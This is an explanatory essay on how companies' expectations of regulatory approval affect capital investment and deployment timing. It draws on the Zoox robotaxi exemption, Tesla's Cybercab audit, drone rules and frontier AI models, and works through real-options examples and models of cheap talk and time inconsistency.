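# How expected regulatory approval shapes AI investment and the timing of deployment

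## What does a company have to guess about future rules?

Companies that develop advanced AI systems often pay for them long before they can sell them. In the meantime, a government may decide whether the product can go on the market, when, and under what conditions, so companies have to invest based on a forecast of what officials will do. The forecast affects how much a company spends, what it buys and when it releases the product, and a change in the forecast can affect only one of these.

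In June 2025, for example, Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary that makes self-driving taxis, opened a 220,000-square-foot factory in Hayward, California, with room to eventually build more than 10,000 vehicles a year. Zoox had not yet launched a commercial service (Mathews, 2025, *Amazon-owned Zoox just opened a 220,000-square-foot manufacturing facility*). Its vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, while federal safety standards for cars require a brake pedal, among other things. Zoox maintained at the time that its vehicle met every standard, but two months later it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that writes and enforces those standards, to exempt it from parts of eight of them. NHTSA agreed in July 2026. Zoox then scheduled its first paid rides for August 10, nearly fourteen months after the factory opened (AutoTechInsight, *Zoox starts paid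 Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*).

An approval is any official act, such as a license, exemption, certificate or informal clearance, that a company needs or believes it needs before it can sell or operate a product. The definition includes belief because companies act on what they think they need. Zoox changed its mind about what it needed within a single summer, though the standards did not change. A company invests at risk if, before it has the approval its product depends on, it spends money it cannot fully recover. Most of what Zoox put into Hayward before July 2026 was invested at risk.

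### Whether, when, on what terms and for how long

Approval may never come. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, also asked for an exemption, which is permission to depart from an existing rule, usually for a limited time or number of units. It never received the exemption, which was for a shuttle called the Origin, InsideEVs reported in its coverage of the Zoox decision. Cruise no longer exists, though it had other troubles as well. An applicant that gets no decision is in some ways worse off than one that is refused, because it has no obvious date on which to stop spending.

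A company also has to guess when approval will come, if it comes at all. Zoox filed its application on August 22, 2025. NHTSA opened the application to public comment more than six months later, in March 2026 (NHTSA, *Zoox*, 2026), and made the grant effective on July 31, 343 days after the filing (NHTSA, 2026).

Building a factory also adds to the time to build, which is the delay between spending the money and having a product ready to deploy. Zoox moved into its Hayward building in 2023 and was making one vehicle a day when it showed off the finished plant two years later, according to TTNews' *Amazon Ramps Up Zoox Robotaxi Factory*. It hoped to reach three an hour in 2026 and 10,000 a year by 2027. If Zoox had waited for its exemption before starting on the building and then worked at the same pace, the line would have started up around the middle of 2028, close to the exemption's expiry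 on July 31, 2028.

The terms of an approval are harder to predict than whether it will be granted. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years, a quarter of what it hoped Hayward would produce annually. Its chief executive, Aicha Evans, had spoken of about 2,000 vehicles for a major city and 500 to 1,000 for smaller markets, so the two-year total would be enough for two large cities and perhaps one or two small ones. The financial effect of the other conditions is harder to estimate. Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public, must keep its remote operators in the United States, must publish maps of where the vehicles run and must report crashes and inappropriate stops, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). State and local officials also have a say, and in California Zoox still needed permits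 from two state bodies before it could charge fares.

The terms of an exemption can also change after it is granted. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* provides for "Operational Authorizations" that the agency may update and widen as the driving system matures. Such changes may suit Zoox well, but a company that signed a lease in 2023 could hardly have quantified their effect in advance.

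A company also has to guess how long permission will last. The U.S. Code's *General exemptions* provision limits an exemption like Zoox's to two years, and the holder can renew it only by applying again and meeting the same tests. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency could revoke the exemption if it saw major safety problems. Zoox expects each vehicle to last about five years or 500,000 miles, well beyond the exemption's term, and NHTSA warned in March that it might set conditions that apply for a vehicle's whole useful life.

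Zoox's exemption could also lose its value because NHTSA is rewriting the standards that assume a human driver. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* raises the possibility that individual exemptions will become unnecessary once the work is complete. That would remove the cap for Zoox, but it would also let in rivals that never spent a year applying.

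Companies make these forecasts partly from informal signals, such as speeches, letters, posts, briefings or drafts, that suggest how officials will act but do not bind them. When Zoox opened its factory, the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, had already said it planned to speed up exemptions. A safe harbor is firmer than these signals because it promises a company protection from a penalty, a lawsuit or a further requirement if the company meets stated conditions. How firm it is depends on who made the promise and whether a successor can withdraw it.

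Outsiders seldom see the odds a company assigns to future rules, but investors make their own guesses, which show up in share prices. In an event study, researchers infer what investors think of a piece of news from how share prices move when it breaks.

### Building a capability and deploying it

Companies make separate decisions about capability investment and deployment. Capability investment is spending that makes an AI system able to do more, whether on research, chips, training runs, vehicles or factories. Deployment is releasing the system to customers or putting it onto public roads, airspace or networks. A rule can delay deployment for years while barely affecting spending on capability.

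Waiting for an exemption delayed Zoox's fares but not its factory or its driving. The company had carried employees and invited guests since 2023, and by the time the exemption arrived it was giving the public free rides as part of testing. NHTSA has a separate exemption for research and demonstrations, which many companies have used. Between 2016 and 2024, by NHTSA's count, the agency exempted 347 imported self-driving vehicles for 295 projects in 31 states. This driving gave companies data, experience and capability before they could build a business on it.

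The gap between developing a model and releasing it can be wider for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A company that can't release such a model to customers can still use it for its own research and coding, so it gets some return from the training run even if approval never comes. A legal limit on the size of training runs would instead slow capability gains while leaving companies free to release models they had already trained.

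The decision to invest before approval therefore depends heavily on what else the money could do. Redeployable investment keeps much of its value if approval fails, because it can serve another product, market or internal use. Chips that trained one model can train the next. The Hayward building was a bus factory before Zoox took it over, and Zoox converted its older assembly site, in Fremont, to fitting sensors and software to its test cars. Buildings are fairly easy to reuse, but a 21-station line designed for a carriage with inward-facing seats and no steering wheel probably is not. Doubt about approval ought to weigh most on that kind of spending. The argument for delay is the option value of waiting, which is what a company gains by putting off an irreversible investment until it has learned more. Whether that gain exceeds the loss from arriving late depends on the odds of approval,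 the sums involved and the time needed to build.

### Strict rules and uncertain rules

Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing what a rule will require, when it will apply or how officials will enforce it. A company can face this uncertainty even if it expects the eventual rule to be mild, while a strict rule can be easy to plan for if it is already known. For example, the U.S. Code's limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles a year is severe for anyone who wants to run a national taxi fleet, but because manufacturers know the limit in advance, they can build a small factory, lobby for a higher limit or put steering wheels in their cars.

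Drone companies in the United States have long had to guess about future rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, generally requires operators to keep small drones in sight unless it has given them specific permission to do otherwise. Congress first told the agency to bring drones into the national airspace in 2012, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. A proposed rule known as Part 108 would open the way to routine flights out of sight. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects that this could change emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics. The rules are moving in the companies' favor, but Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final text was still under federal review on December 3, 2026, with a deadline that month. Companies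 choosing an aircraft design that autumn had to do so without knowing the final requirements.

Companies can also be unsure how a regulator will interpret existing rules. In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how the car standards applied to a design with no driving controls. NHTSA replied in February 2016 that a manufacturer could not validly certify a vehicle unless the agency could run its own test procedures on it. The test for electronic stability control uses a machine that turns the steering wheel, so a car without one could not pass. Builders of such cars would have to seek an exemption or wait for new standards. For almost five years manufacturers interpreted the agency's position differently, and some went on certifying untestable vehicles while others felt they could not. NHTSA (2020) acknowledged this difference when it withdrew that part of the letter and called its earlier reading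 too restrictive.

The withdrawal left some questions open because some standards require a particular piece of equipment regardless of the test. Zoox listed the missing brake pedal among its reasons for seeking an exemption. Tesla's Cybercab also has no pedals, but Tesla certified that the car met every applicable standard and began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit the same day, partly to learn how much Tesla had relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply. The two companies thus made opposite guesses about what the rule required of them, and as of early November 2026 NHTSA had not said publicly whether Tesla's was right.

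### Five kinds of approval

What a company must guess depends heavily on the kind of approval it faces. American drone operators need permission before they fly drones out of sight. American car makers work under self-certification, which means they declare that their own vehicles meet the rules. The regulator, NHTSA, does not inspect new models before they go on sale, but typically buys certified vehicles and tests them. A manufacturer that cannot honestly certify a vehicle can seek an exemption.

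In the United States, government review of AI models has usually been voluntary. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models, largely by agreement with the companies that make them. This testing works well with staged release, in which a company first gives a model to a few selected users and later widens access. In the European Union, the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Most of the Act imposes duties without requiring companies to get approval first, but it bans a few uses and requires an outside assessment for some others.

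| Kind of approval | Example | Who carries the cost of delay | What the company can do before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited until approved | US drones flown out of the operator's sight | The company, and the customers who go without | Build aircraft, test them, fly within sight or under individual permissions |
| Self-certification with later checks | New cars in the US | Mainly the public, if officials find a fault late; the company risks a recall | Nearly everything, including sales |
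| Exemption | Zoox's robotaxi | The company | Build the factory, test, carry passengers without charge |
| Voluntary pre-release review | CAISI's testing of AI models | The company, for as long as it agrees to wait | Train the model, use it internally, give it to selected users; the law does not stop a wider release |
| Obligations without prior permission | Most of the EU AI Act | Nobody waits for an official; the company pays to prepare and may face fines later | Release as soon as it meets the duties |

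The Cybercab shows how delay affects a company when regulators check a vehicle after deployment. A week after opening its audit, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until October 30. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla then marked its entire reply confidential. The audit did not by itself require Tesla to stop carrying passengers, so the company lost little by taking longer to answer. Zoox, by contrast, went without fares for much longer than Tesla spent on its answers.

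Companies still have to make forecasts under self-certification and the European approach. A company that can release at once may hold back if it fears a recall or a fine, and it may hurry if it expects grandfathering, which spares products already on the market from a new rule or gives them longer to comply. The AI Act grandfathers general-purpose models released before its duties for them began.

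Small procedural choices can also change these costs. Alongside the Zoox grant, NHTSA announced a rule that lets it extend an exemption to vehicles built before the exemption took effect. A manufacturer that stockpiles robotaxis while it waits for an exemption may now be able to put them into paid service. Previously, it risked being left with vehicles that could only give free rides.

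## When does it pay to build before the rules are settled?

A manufacturer that stockpiles robotaxis while it waits for an exemption is betting that the exemption will come. The economists Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel studied this kind of bet in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), a working paper on projects that a company cannot undo once it has paid for them. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a general theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* and gave a short introduction to it in *The New Option View of Investment* (1995).

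The usual textbook test for an investment is whether its net present value is positive. Net present value is the sum of the expected profits, each discounted for how far off it is, minus the cost. Dixit and Pindyck object that this treats every project as now or never. Most companies can also invest later, when they know more, and a company that invests today gives up that chance. The chance has value, so a project that is profitable on average may still be worth less than waiting.

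### One factory and one ruling

Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a factory that makes a single product. The factory takes two years to build, and the government will decide in two years whether the product can be sold. If the government approves it, the company launches a product worth $200 million at launch, counting all later profits. If not, the factory is worthless. A dollar received a year from now is worth $0.90 today, so a dollar received two years from now is worth $0.81. The probability of approval is p.

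If the company builds now, it pays 100 today and has a probability p of receiving 200 in two years, which is worth 162 today. Its expected profit is 162p − 100. By the textbook test, the company should build if it estimates that p is above 100/162, or about 0.62, because the expected profit is then positive.

If the company waits, it spends nothing unless the ruling is yes. After a yes, it pays 100, builds for two years and launches in year four. On the day of a yes ruling, that plan is worth 162 − 100 = 62, or 50.22 in today's money, so waiting is worth 50.22p.

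At p = 0.8, building now has an expected profit of 29.6, compared with 40.2 for waiting. After a yes, the company that built early makes 62 and the company that waited makes 50.22, a difference of 11.78. After a no, the early builder loses 100 and the company that waited loses nothing. Building early therefore has the higher expected profit only if a yes is more than about eight and a half times as likely as a no, which means p must be above about 0.89.

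A company that puts the chance of approval between 62 and 89 percent has a profitable project but also a good reason to delay starting it.

With the same numbers, a company can have reason to build sooner under a strict but certain rule than under an uncertain one that is better on average. Suppose everyone knows that the government will allow the product on terms that cut its value from 200 to 140. Building now yields 0.81 × 140 − 100 = 13.4 and waiting yields only 10.9, so the company starts today. If the company instead has a 0.8 chance of the full 200, its product is worth 160 on average, but it should wait so that it can learn whether it will get the 200 before it builds. Under the strict rule, it has nothing to learn by waiting.

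### How long the ruling takes

A known delay in approval does much less damage than uncertainty about approval. Jeon (2024), in *Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment*, modeled a company that must wait for a ban to end before it can earn anything, and named robotaxis and drone delivery among the markets that regulation has held back. If the company knows how long the ban and construction will each last, and construction takes longer, the ban changes nothing, because the company would have had nothing to sell during the ban anyway. In the paper's example, a company certain of approval makes 62 with or without a two-year ban.

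A longer review need not make the company more cautious either. If the ruling were four years away, a factory started today would stand idle for two years, so the company would wait two years and then face the same choice, with the same threshold of 0.89. But it can time construction this way only if it knows the date of the ruling. When Zoox moved into its Hayward building in 2023, it could not have known that the exemption would arrive in July 2026.

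The time the product takes to build matters more. If it took one year, the company could start a year before the ruling and pay 90 in today's money, for an expected profit of 162p − 90. Waiting would be worth 64.8p, because the company would lose only one year of sales, and the threshold would rise to 0.93. If the product took no time to build, the company would do no better by spending before the ruling, whatever the odds. Jeon likewise found that a company never invests under a ban if building takes no time.

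Jeon also found that uncertainty about the date can help. A product that is equally likely to be ready in one year or three is worth 162.9 today on average, while one that will certainly be ready in two years is worth 162, because receiving the money a year early adds more to its present value than receiving it a year late takes away. For the same reason, a ban of uncertain length can do less harm than a fixed ban with the same average length. The gain in this example is less than one percent and applies to uncertainty about when the company may sell, whereas the 0.89 comes from uncertainty about whether it may sell at all.

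### Changing one assumption at a time

The example assumes that the company loses no customers by waiting. Suppose instead that a rival builds early, and that a company entering two years later finds half of its market gone. Its product would then be worth 100 at launch, or 81 when discounted to the day it would have to pay 100 for a factory, so it would not build. Because waiting is worth nothing, building now only needs a positive expected value, and the threshold falls from 0.89 to 0.62. Waiting is worthless whenever the rival takes more than 38 percent of the market. If the rival takes a quarter, the threshold is 0.69.

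The case for building early depends on the company still getting its 200. If the whole market is worth 200 and both companies build now, each gets 100, for a loss of 19, even if approval is certain. Rivalry is a good reason to build at risk if a company expects to be first or the market has room for two. Otherwise, it can lead both companies into a loss that neither would have chosen alone.

The calculation changes if the factory still has value after a refusal. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, shows that a company is more willing to invest if it can pull out later. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* uses a single number to measure how much of an investment a company can recover. If the company can put 90 of its 100 to another use after a refusal, it gets that 90 back in two years, worth 72.9 today. Building now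 then yields 162p + 72.9(1 − p) − 100, or 89.1p − 27.1, which beats waiting when p is above 0.70.

| Change to the example | Building before the ruling yields | Waiting yields | Build early if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 162p − 100 | 50.22p | 0.89 |
| A rival takes a quarter of a latecomer's market | 162p − 100 | 17.42p | 0.69 |
| A rival takes half of it | 162p − 100 | 0 | 0.62 |
| The company can reuse 50 of the 100 | 121.5p − 59.5 | 50.22p | 0.83 |
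| The company can reuse 90 of the 100 | 89.1p − 27.1 | 50.22p | 0.70 |
| The product is worth 400 | 324p − 100 | 181.44p | 0.70 |
| The product takes one year to build | 162p − 90 | 64.8p | 0.93 |
| A rival takes half and the company can reuse 90 | 89.1p − 27.1 | 0 | 0.30 |

Spending that a company can reuse should respond less to expected approval than spending on a single-purpose factory. Suppose a new government takes office and companies lower their estimate of p, the probability of approval, from 0.95 to 0.75. The owner of the single-purpose project was going to build and now waits. A company that can reuse 90 percent of its spending builds in both cases. Its expected profit falls by only about half as much as the single-purpose owner's, because it loses much less if approval is refused.

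A company can reuse most of its general AI research if a product isn't approved, but little of a production line for cars without steering wheels. A company may well have both, in which case bad news about approval should stop the production line but not the research.

The last row of the table combines reuse with rivalry, and the threshold drops to 0.30. At that threshold, a company should build even though it expects to be refused. A developer of frontier models with close competitors is in roughly this position, if its product needs approval at all, which is a reason to expect investment in capabilities to continue even when approval is doubtful.

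The figure of 90 is somewhat doubtful because resale value depends on demand from other companies. Chips keep much of their value after one company's model is refused, but they would be worth less after a rule that stopped every company from training, since everyone's equipment would go on the market at once. Reusing the equipment within the company or in a country with different rules is safer.

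### Investment that stops and then surges

A company with many projects can put them all off when it is unsure about future policy. Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, modeled a firm that receives a steady flow of investment opportunities, such as sites for new shops, and can use each one immediately or save it for later. The government announces the date of a tax change but not the new rate. Stokey proved that, however small the uncertainty, the firm stops investing for some period before that date and then invests in a burst when it learns the rate.

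The proof compares the cost of a short pause with the gain from it. A firm that holds back its projects in the last few weeks before the tax rate is settled loses a little revenue. In return, it can size each project for the actual rate instead of a guess, which matters because a project's size is fixed once it is built. If the firm halves the length of the pause, the saving falls by half, but the lost revenue falls to a quarter, because half as many projects are delayed and each is delayed half as long. The saving therefore exceeds the lost revenue if the pause is short enough.

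In Stokey's numerical example, a 25 percent tax rate will change in six months, falling to 15 percent with probability 0.55 or rising to 35 percent with probability 0.45. Although a cut is slightly more likely and the firm starts with only three-quarters of the capital it would want in the long run at the current rate, it stops investing entirely on the day of the announcement and lets its capital wear down for the full six months. It pays out its earnings for the first month and a half, then saves cash to invest once the new rate is known. If the tax rises, the firm builds all its stored projects at once and has money left over. If the tax falls, it wants to make each project bigger, so it runs out of cash and has to finish investing over the following months. Stokey points out that the firm gains little from this strategy in the example.

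Stokey's firm always waits, while the company with the factory builds early if p is above 0.89. They differ because the factory takes two years to build. In Stokey's model, a project earns money as soon as the firm pays for it, so waiting for the announcement does not put the firm behind. The company with the factory would fall behind if it waited, so the pause before a ruling should be shorter or absent in industries where building takes a long time.

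Two more conditions limit the result. First, the opportunities must belong to the firm, or at least probably still be there later. If any rival could take a project at once, companies would compete to be first and none would wait. Stokey therefore expected longer delays in industries where products differ a lot. Second, the decision must be reasonably near. If its date is random and the chance of a decision in any given month is small enough, the firm keeps investing as if no decision were pending. A rule that has been in preparation for ten years may delay less investment than one due in six months, at least among companies that can already sell something.

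Stokey thought the argument would also apply to financial regulation, trade and energy policy. Under this argument, investment should fall before the decision and then overshoot, whereas a strict rule that only made projects less profitable would not cause a rebound.

### When the application is itself an investment

Companies in these models wait for a ruling, but in practice somebody usually has to apply for one, which takes money and time. In *Environmental Impact Assessment and Investment under Uncertainty*, Saphores, Gravel and Bernard (2003) studied a plan by Hydro-Québec, Quebec's provincially owned utility, to build a 1,250-megawatt link to Ontario's power grid so that it could buy electricity when it was cheap and sell when it was expensive. The link would cost about C$185 million and take two years to build. The company first had to go through an environmental review, which could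 take another two years and cost about C$2 million. The ministry would not estimate the chance of approval, so the economists assumed 50 percent.

The C$2 million gives the company the option to spend C$185 million later, if the price of electricity still makes that attractive. The company starts the review once the yearly profit it could make from the link passes a certain level. Saphores and colleagues give a formula for that level when profits grow steadily without random swings, and their figures put it at about C$21.4 million a year. The level is C$22.0 million if the odds of approval are 25 percent and C$21.2 million if they are 75 percent. The difference is small because the company spends so little before the ruling. The odds matter more when profits swing widely.

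An application fee of 2 also changes little in the factory example. Waiting is worth 50.22p − 2, so applying pays whenever the probability of approval is above 4 percent. The company pays the fee either way, so the threshold for building early stays at 0.89. Because the fee is so low, a large number of applications is weak evidence that the applicants are confident of approval.

How long an approval lasts affects both when a company applies and when it builds. Saphores and colleagues compare building permissions that lapse after three, five, seven or ten years, or never. If the approval is shorter-lived, the company waits longer to start the review, because it will have less time to pick a good moment to build and wants to be surer of using the permission. If the approval lasts longer, the company applies sooner but can then wait for higher profits before it starts construction.

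Unlike Hydro-Québec, Zoox could build before it had approval, and for a company in that position a short approval has the opposite effect. If Zoox had waited for its exemption before starting a factory, the exemption would have been close to expiry by the time the factory was ready. Waiting would therefore have been worth almost nothing unless the company could count on a renewal. This has the same effect as a rival taking the whole market, and it lowers the threshold to 0.62.

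### Pilots and staged release

Many companies choose something between building everything and building nothing. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), the investor Gaurav Tewari works out when that pays for businesses deciding whether to adopt AI while the technology keeps improving. Such a business can deploy now, wait a period, or pay for a small pilot to learn more before deciding. More uncertainty raises the value of both waiting and piloting, because the business can still avoid a bad outcome and keep a good one. It doesn't raise the value of deploying now, which depends only on the average outcome. A pilot is better than simply waiting exactly when what the business learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

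The same reasoning applies when approval is uncertain. Suppose the company with the factory spends 10 now on prototypes and a test fleet, so that if approved it can build in one year instead of two. This pilot is worth 64.8p − 10, where p is the chance of approval. It is better than waiting when p is above 0.69, and better than building the whole factory now unless p is above 0.93, so the company should run the pilot between those two figures. The pilot replaces waiting in nearly all of the cases where the company would have waited despite a decent chance of approval, and replaces building in some of the cases where it would have built. Research exemptions for test vehicles make such pilots possible, and a regulator that allows trials at low cost probably gets more early spending, though on smaller and more cautious projects.

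Software companies can also release a product in pieces. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) treats each AI release as an option that a company decides when to use. A patch, such as a fine-tuned version or a price change, is cheap and easy to reverse. A pivot to a new base model costs more and is harder to reverse. In the model, a company patches often, pivots rarely, and stops publishing test results for a short period before a big release. Debt can distort the timing of pivots, within limits, but does not affect patches. Buhai proposed ways to check these predictions against release notes and published evaluations but did not report doing so. The distinction between patches and pivots is the most relevant part here. A company that can withdraw a release has less to lose from a hostile reaction by officials, so doubt about rules would probably delay new base models much more than updates to old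 ones.

Staged release can also benefit the public. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both use an AI model to search for holes in the bank's software. If the bank gets the model first, it can repair holes before the attack begins, and its liability for a breach determines how hard it tries to do so. Heavier liability is not always better, because an attacker who expects quick repairs hurries, and the bank may spend more on defense than it saves in harm. Depending on the costs, the best policy may be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it at once, and the head start should be shorter when wide access is more valuable. A developer's wait before full release could therefore vary a lot between models, even under a sensible and predictable government.

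### Reasons to hurry

A company that can already sell its product but expects a restriction has the opposite incentive to the company above, which needs permission. Suppose a rule will take effect in two years and cut the product's value from 200 to 140, but officials will exempt any product already on the market. A company that launches just before the rule takes effect gets 200, while one that launches just after gets 140. The difference of 60 is worth 0.81 × 60 = 48.6 today, so the company would pay up to 48.6 on top of the original 100 to be sure of launching in time. That money would go toward overtime, extra suppliers and other ways to speed up the launch, without improving the product.

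The company might also cut corners, because it gains more from launching an unfinished version worth 150 before the deadline than a finished one worth 140 after it. If flaws in the early version hurt other people, the company does not count that harm, and the grandfathering clause will have caused some of the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

These amounts fall when the company is uncertain. It would pay only 24.3 if the rule has an even chance of coming, or if it expects the rule but gives even odds that officials will keep their word about sparing existing products. If the rule will apply to old products too, the company gains nothing by launching before it. The EU's AI Act falls in between, giving general-purpose models already on the market extra time to comply but not a permanent exemption. Extra time is worth less than the full 48.6, and a product with a short life would gain relatively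 more from it.

Research on subsidies points the same way. In *The effects of possible policy withdrawal on investment timing and investment size*, Nagy and Kort (2018) studied a tax credit that the government might permanently abolish. When abolition is more likely, a company invests sooner but in a smaller project, because an early investor builds for current demand. Dixit and Pindyck had found in their 1994 book that the prospect of a future credit makes companies wait, and that a government that wants investment quickly should offer the credit and promise to remove it soon, though they doubted that anyone would believe the promise.

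A company collects a tax credit once, on the day it invests, and cannot lose it afterward. Nagy and Kort compare this with earlier work on a price premium, which a company receives for as long as the policy lasts. In that work, a small risk of abolition still brings investment forward, but a large one delays it because companies do not want to operate without the premium. Permission to run a robotaxi service is more like the premium. Unless officials protect existing fleets, a company that expects the next administration to revoke the permission has less reason to enter the market early, and possibly a reason to stay out.

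A company may also deploy early to change the rule itself. At p = 0.8, building early was worth 29.6 and waiting 40.2. If a finished factory, a test fleet with a good record or a few hundred local jobs would raise the probability of approval to 0.87, building early would be worth 40.9 and the company should go ahead. An increase of about six and a half percentage points would make the two options equal. Tesla began charging for Cybercab rides before NHTSA had said whether the car met the standards. It may have hoped to influence the decision, though it could equally have believed that the car complied.

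Officials may also favor whichever company applies first. In *Investment under uncertainty, competition and regulation* (2013), two companies compete for one opportunity, and a regulator decides which of them gets it. Standard models settle such ties with a coin toss. One justification is that local governments may approve whoever is first in line or choose on arbitrary grounds. A coin toss gives each company at most a 0.5 chance of approval, and at those odds building early loses 19 on average. Companies in that position are better off applying quickly and waiting to build, unless officials count the factory as part of being ready.

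Building first also weakens a company's bargaining position. Before it has spent anything, the company will reject any terms that leave the product worth less than about 123, because 0.81 × 123 is roughly what the factory costs. Once it has paid for the factory, it will accept nearly any terms that leave it some operating profit. Officials who understand this can demand large concessions, such as caps on numbers, local jobs or data. Whether building early helps or hurts the company with the regulator probably depends on how many other people want the product by then, since a service with a million riders is harder to refuse than an empty factory.

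### What the models leave out

Few companies seem to make their decisions with these models. The magazine CFO reported that in a 2000 survey of 451 senior executives by the consultancy Bain, 9 percent used option methods, and 32 percent of those who used them gave them up that year. In a 2002 survey of 205 finance chiefs at large American companies, 11.4 percent used them. The surveys are old, and a company can get the right answer without the formal method. The factory example is just a scenario analysis with two scenarios, and about two-thirds of the finance chiefs used scenario analysis. Still, a company that works from a simple profit forecast will start at 0.62, when it ought to require a threshold like 0.89.

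Optimism can also lead a company to build too early, because p is its own estimate and people who found companies to build robotaxis or frontier models tend to believe in them. If the true odds are 0.7 and the company believes 0.9, it builds now and expects a profit of 45.8. The real expected profit is 13.4, and waiting would have been worth 35.2. The mistake costs 21.8, more than a fifth of the investment. No market corrects p as it would a price or an interest rate, and a company may face only one such ruling, so it may never find out how good its estimates are.

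Financing can lead a company to build sooner or later. Stokey's model assumes that the firm cannot borrow and saves up for the burst of investment, while Tewari's leaves financing out. A young company gains nothing from waiting if it will run out of cash before the ruling, or if its investors want to see a factory before they fund another year. It should build at a 0.62 probability of approval, as it should if a rival were about to take half its market. Another company with the same product may be unable to raise 100 until it has an approval, so it will not build even at 0.95. Large technology companies that can afford to lose the money face neither pressure, which may be one reason they do so much of the building at risk.

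The example's biggest omission is that it holds p fixed, as if the government decided without looking at what companies do. In a 2005 model by Pawlina and Kort, which Nagy and Kort describe, an authority raises the cost of investing once the market has grown past a trigger that companies cannot see. A little uncertainty about the trigger makes companies invest sooner, and a lot makes them invest later. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes a longer contest in which a government regulates, companies comply, withdraw or move the regulated activity abroad, and the government may then extend its law to reach them there. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law was more favorable to it, and offered the resulting service in Europe. A company that can build under one set of rules and deploy under another has a better option than waiting.

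*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning that comes with time from learning that comes only from using a technology at scale. The factory example has only the first kind, since the ruling comes in two years whatever anyone does. But if officials want to see accident records from a thousand vehicles before they decide, and every company waits for the decision, the records never accumulate and the ruling never comes. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast a company may scale up. They show that such a cap gives the best guarantee against bad outcomes when the regulator does not know how the company learns or what it wants, and that it is the only policy of this kind that officials would have no reason to abandon later. Under a speed limit, a company would have no single ruling to wait for. It would build and deploy a little at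 first, then spend more as the cap rose.

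## How much is an official's signal or a safe-harbor promise worth?

In the factory example, the probability of approval is fixed, but real companies revise their estimate whenever officials publish a draft, give a speech or make a promise. How much they should revise it depends partly on how easily officials could reverse their position.

| Statement | What it takes to reverse it | What the company still has to guess |
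|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature passes another one, or a court strikes it down | How agencies and courts will read it |
| Final rule | The agency proposes a change, takes comments and defends its reasons | How strictly officials will enforce it |
| Exemption | It expires by itself, or the agency revokes it or changes its terms | Whether the agency will renew it |
| Interpretation letter or guidance | The agency withdraws it | Whether a court would agree with it |
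| Executive order | The president signs another one | Whether agencies have the power to do what it says |
| Speech or private assurance | Nothing | Whether the speaker can deliver |

The ranking is only rough. NHTSA's 2016 letter to Google stood for almost five years, while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Dates set by statute can also change. Colorado's AI law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, 2025), but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026. A statement near the top of the table may also be worth less to a particular company than one further down. A statute authorizes exemptions, for example, but Zoox could not charge fares until it had its own two-year exemption.

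### Talk that costs nothing

An official loses almost nothing by signaling approval in a speech, even if the approval never follows. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who has private information and a receiver who must act on the sender's report. The sender can say anything, and the two want slightly different things. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several broad ranges the truth falls in. The closer their interests, the more the receiver can learn.

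Suppose an official knows the odds of approval, which are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, and the company spends in proportion to the odds it believes. The official wants the company to act as if the odds were ten points higher, perhaps because a factory brings jobs. If the official named a figure, the company would subtract ten points, the official would add more to compensate, and soon the company could learn nothing from the figure.

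The official can still credibly say whether the odds are above or below 30 percent. A company that hears "above" will assume 65 percent, the middle of that range, and one that hears "below" will assume 15. If the odds are exactly 30, the official wants the company to act on 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so the official has no preference between the two statements. At higher odds the official prefers to say "above", and at lower odds "below", so the official has no reason to lie. If the official wanted the company to overestimate the odds by 25 points or more, the company could learn nothing from what the official said.

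A regulator may therefore be able to honestly convey only vague encouragement. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that informal talk generally works and the view that nobody should ever believe it. When the Department of Transportation said in 2025 that it planned to speed up exemptions, Zoox could reasonably have taken this as good news about its odds, but could hardly have inferred when it would collect its first fares.

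### Changing policy once the money is spent

An official can make a promise sincerely and still have good reason to break it later, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explain this with a two-period model. Companies' decisions in the first period depend on the policy they expect in the second. By the second period, their investment is already in place, so an official who picks the best available policy ignores how the expected policy affected that investment. Kydland and Prescott show that policy chosen this way generally leaves society worse off than a plan fixed in advance, unless expected policy does not affect early decisions or those decisions have no net effect on welfare.

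Patents are one of their examples. Once somebody has made an invention, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, but if inventors expected the government to do that, they would invent less.

In the factory example, suppose officials promise terms under which the product will be worth 140. Once the factory is built, the company has lost its bargaining power, and the officials would rather add conditions that cut the value to 110. A company that foresees this expects to lose 10.9 (0.81 × 110 − 100) and does not build. Both sides would be better off if the officials could bind themselves to the original terms, because the company would make 13.4 and the public would get the product.

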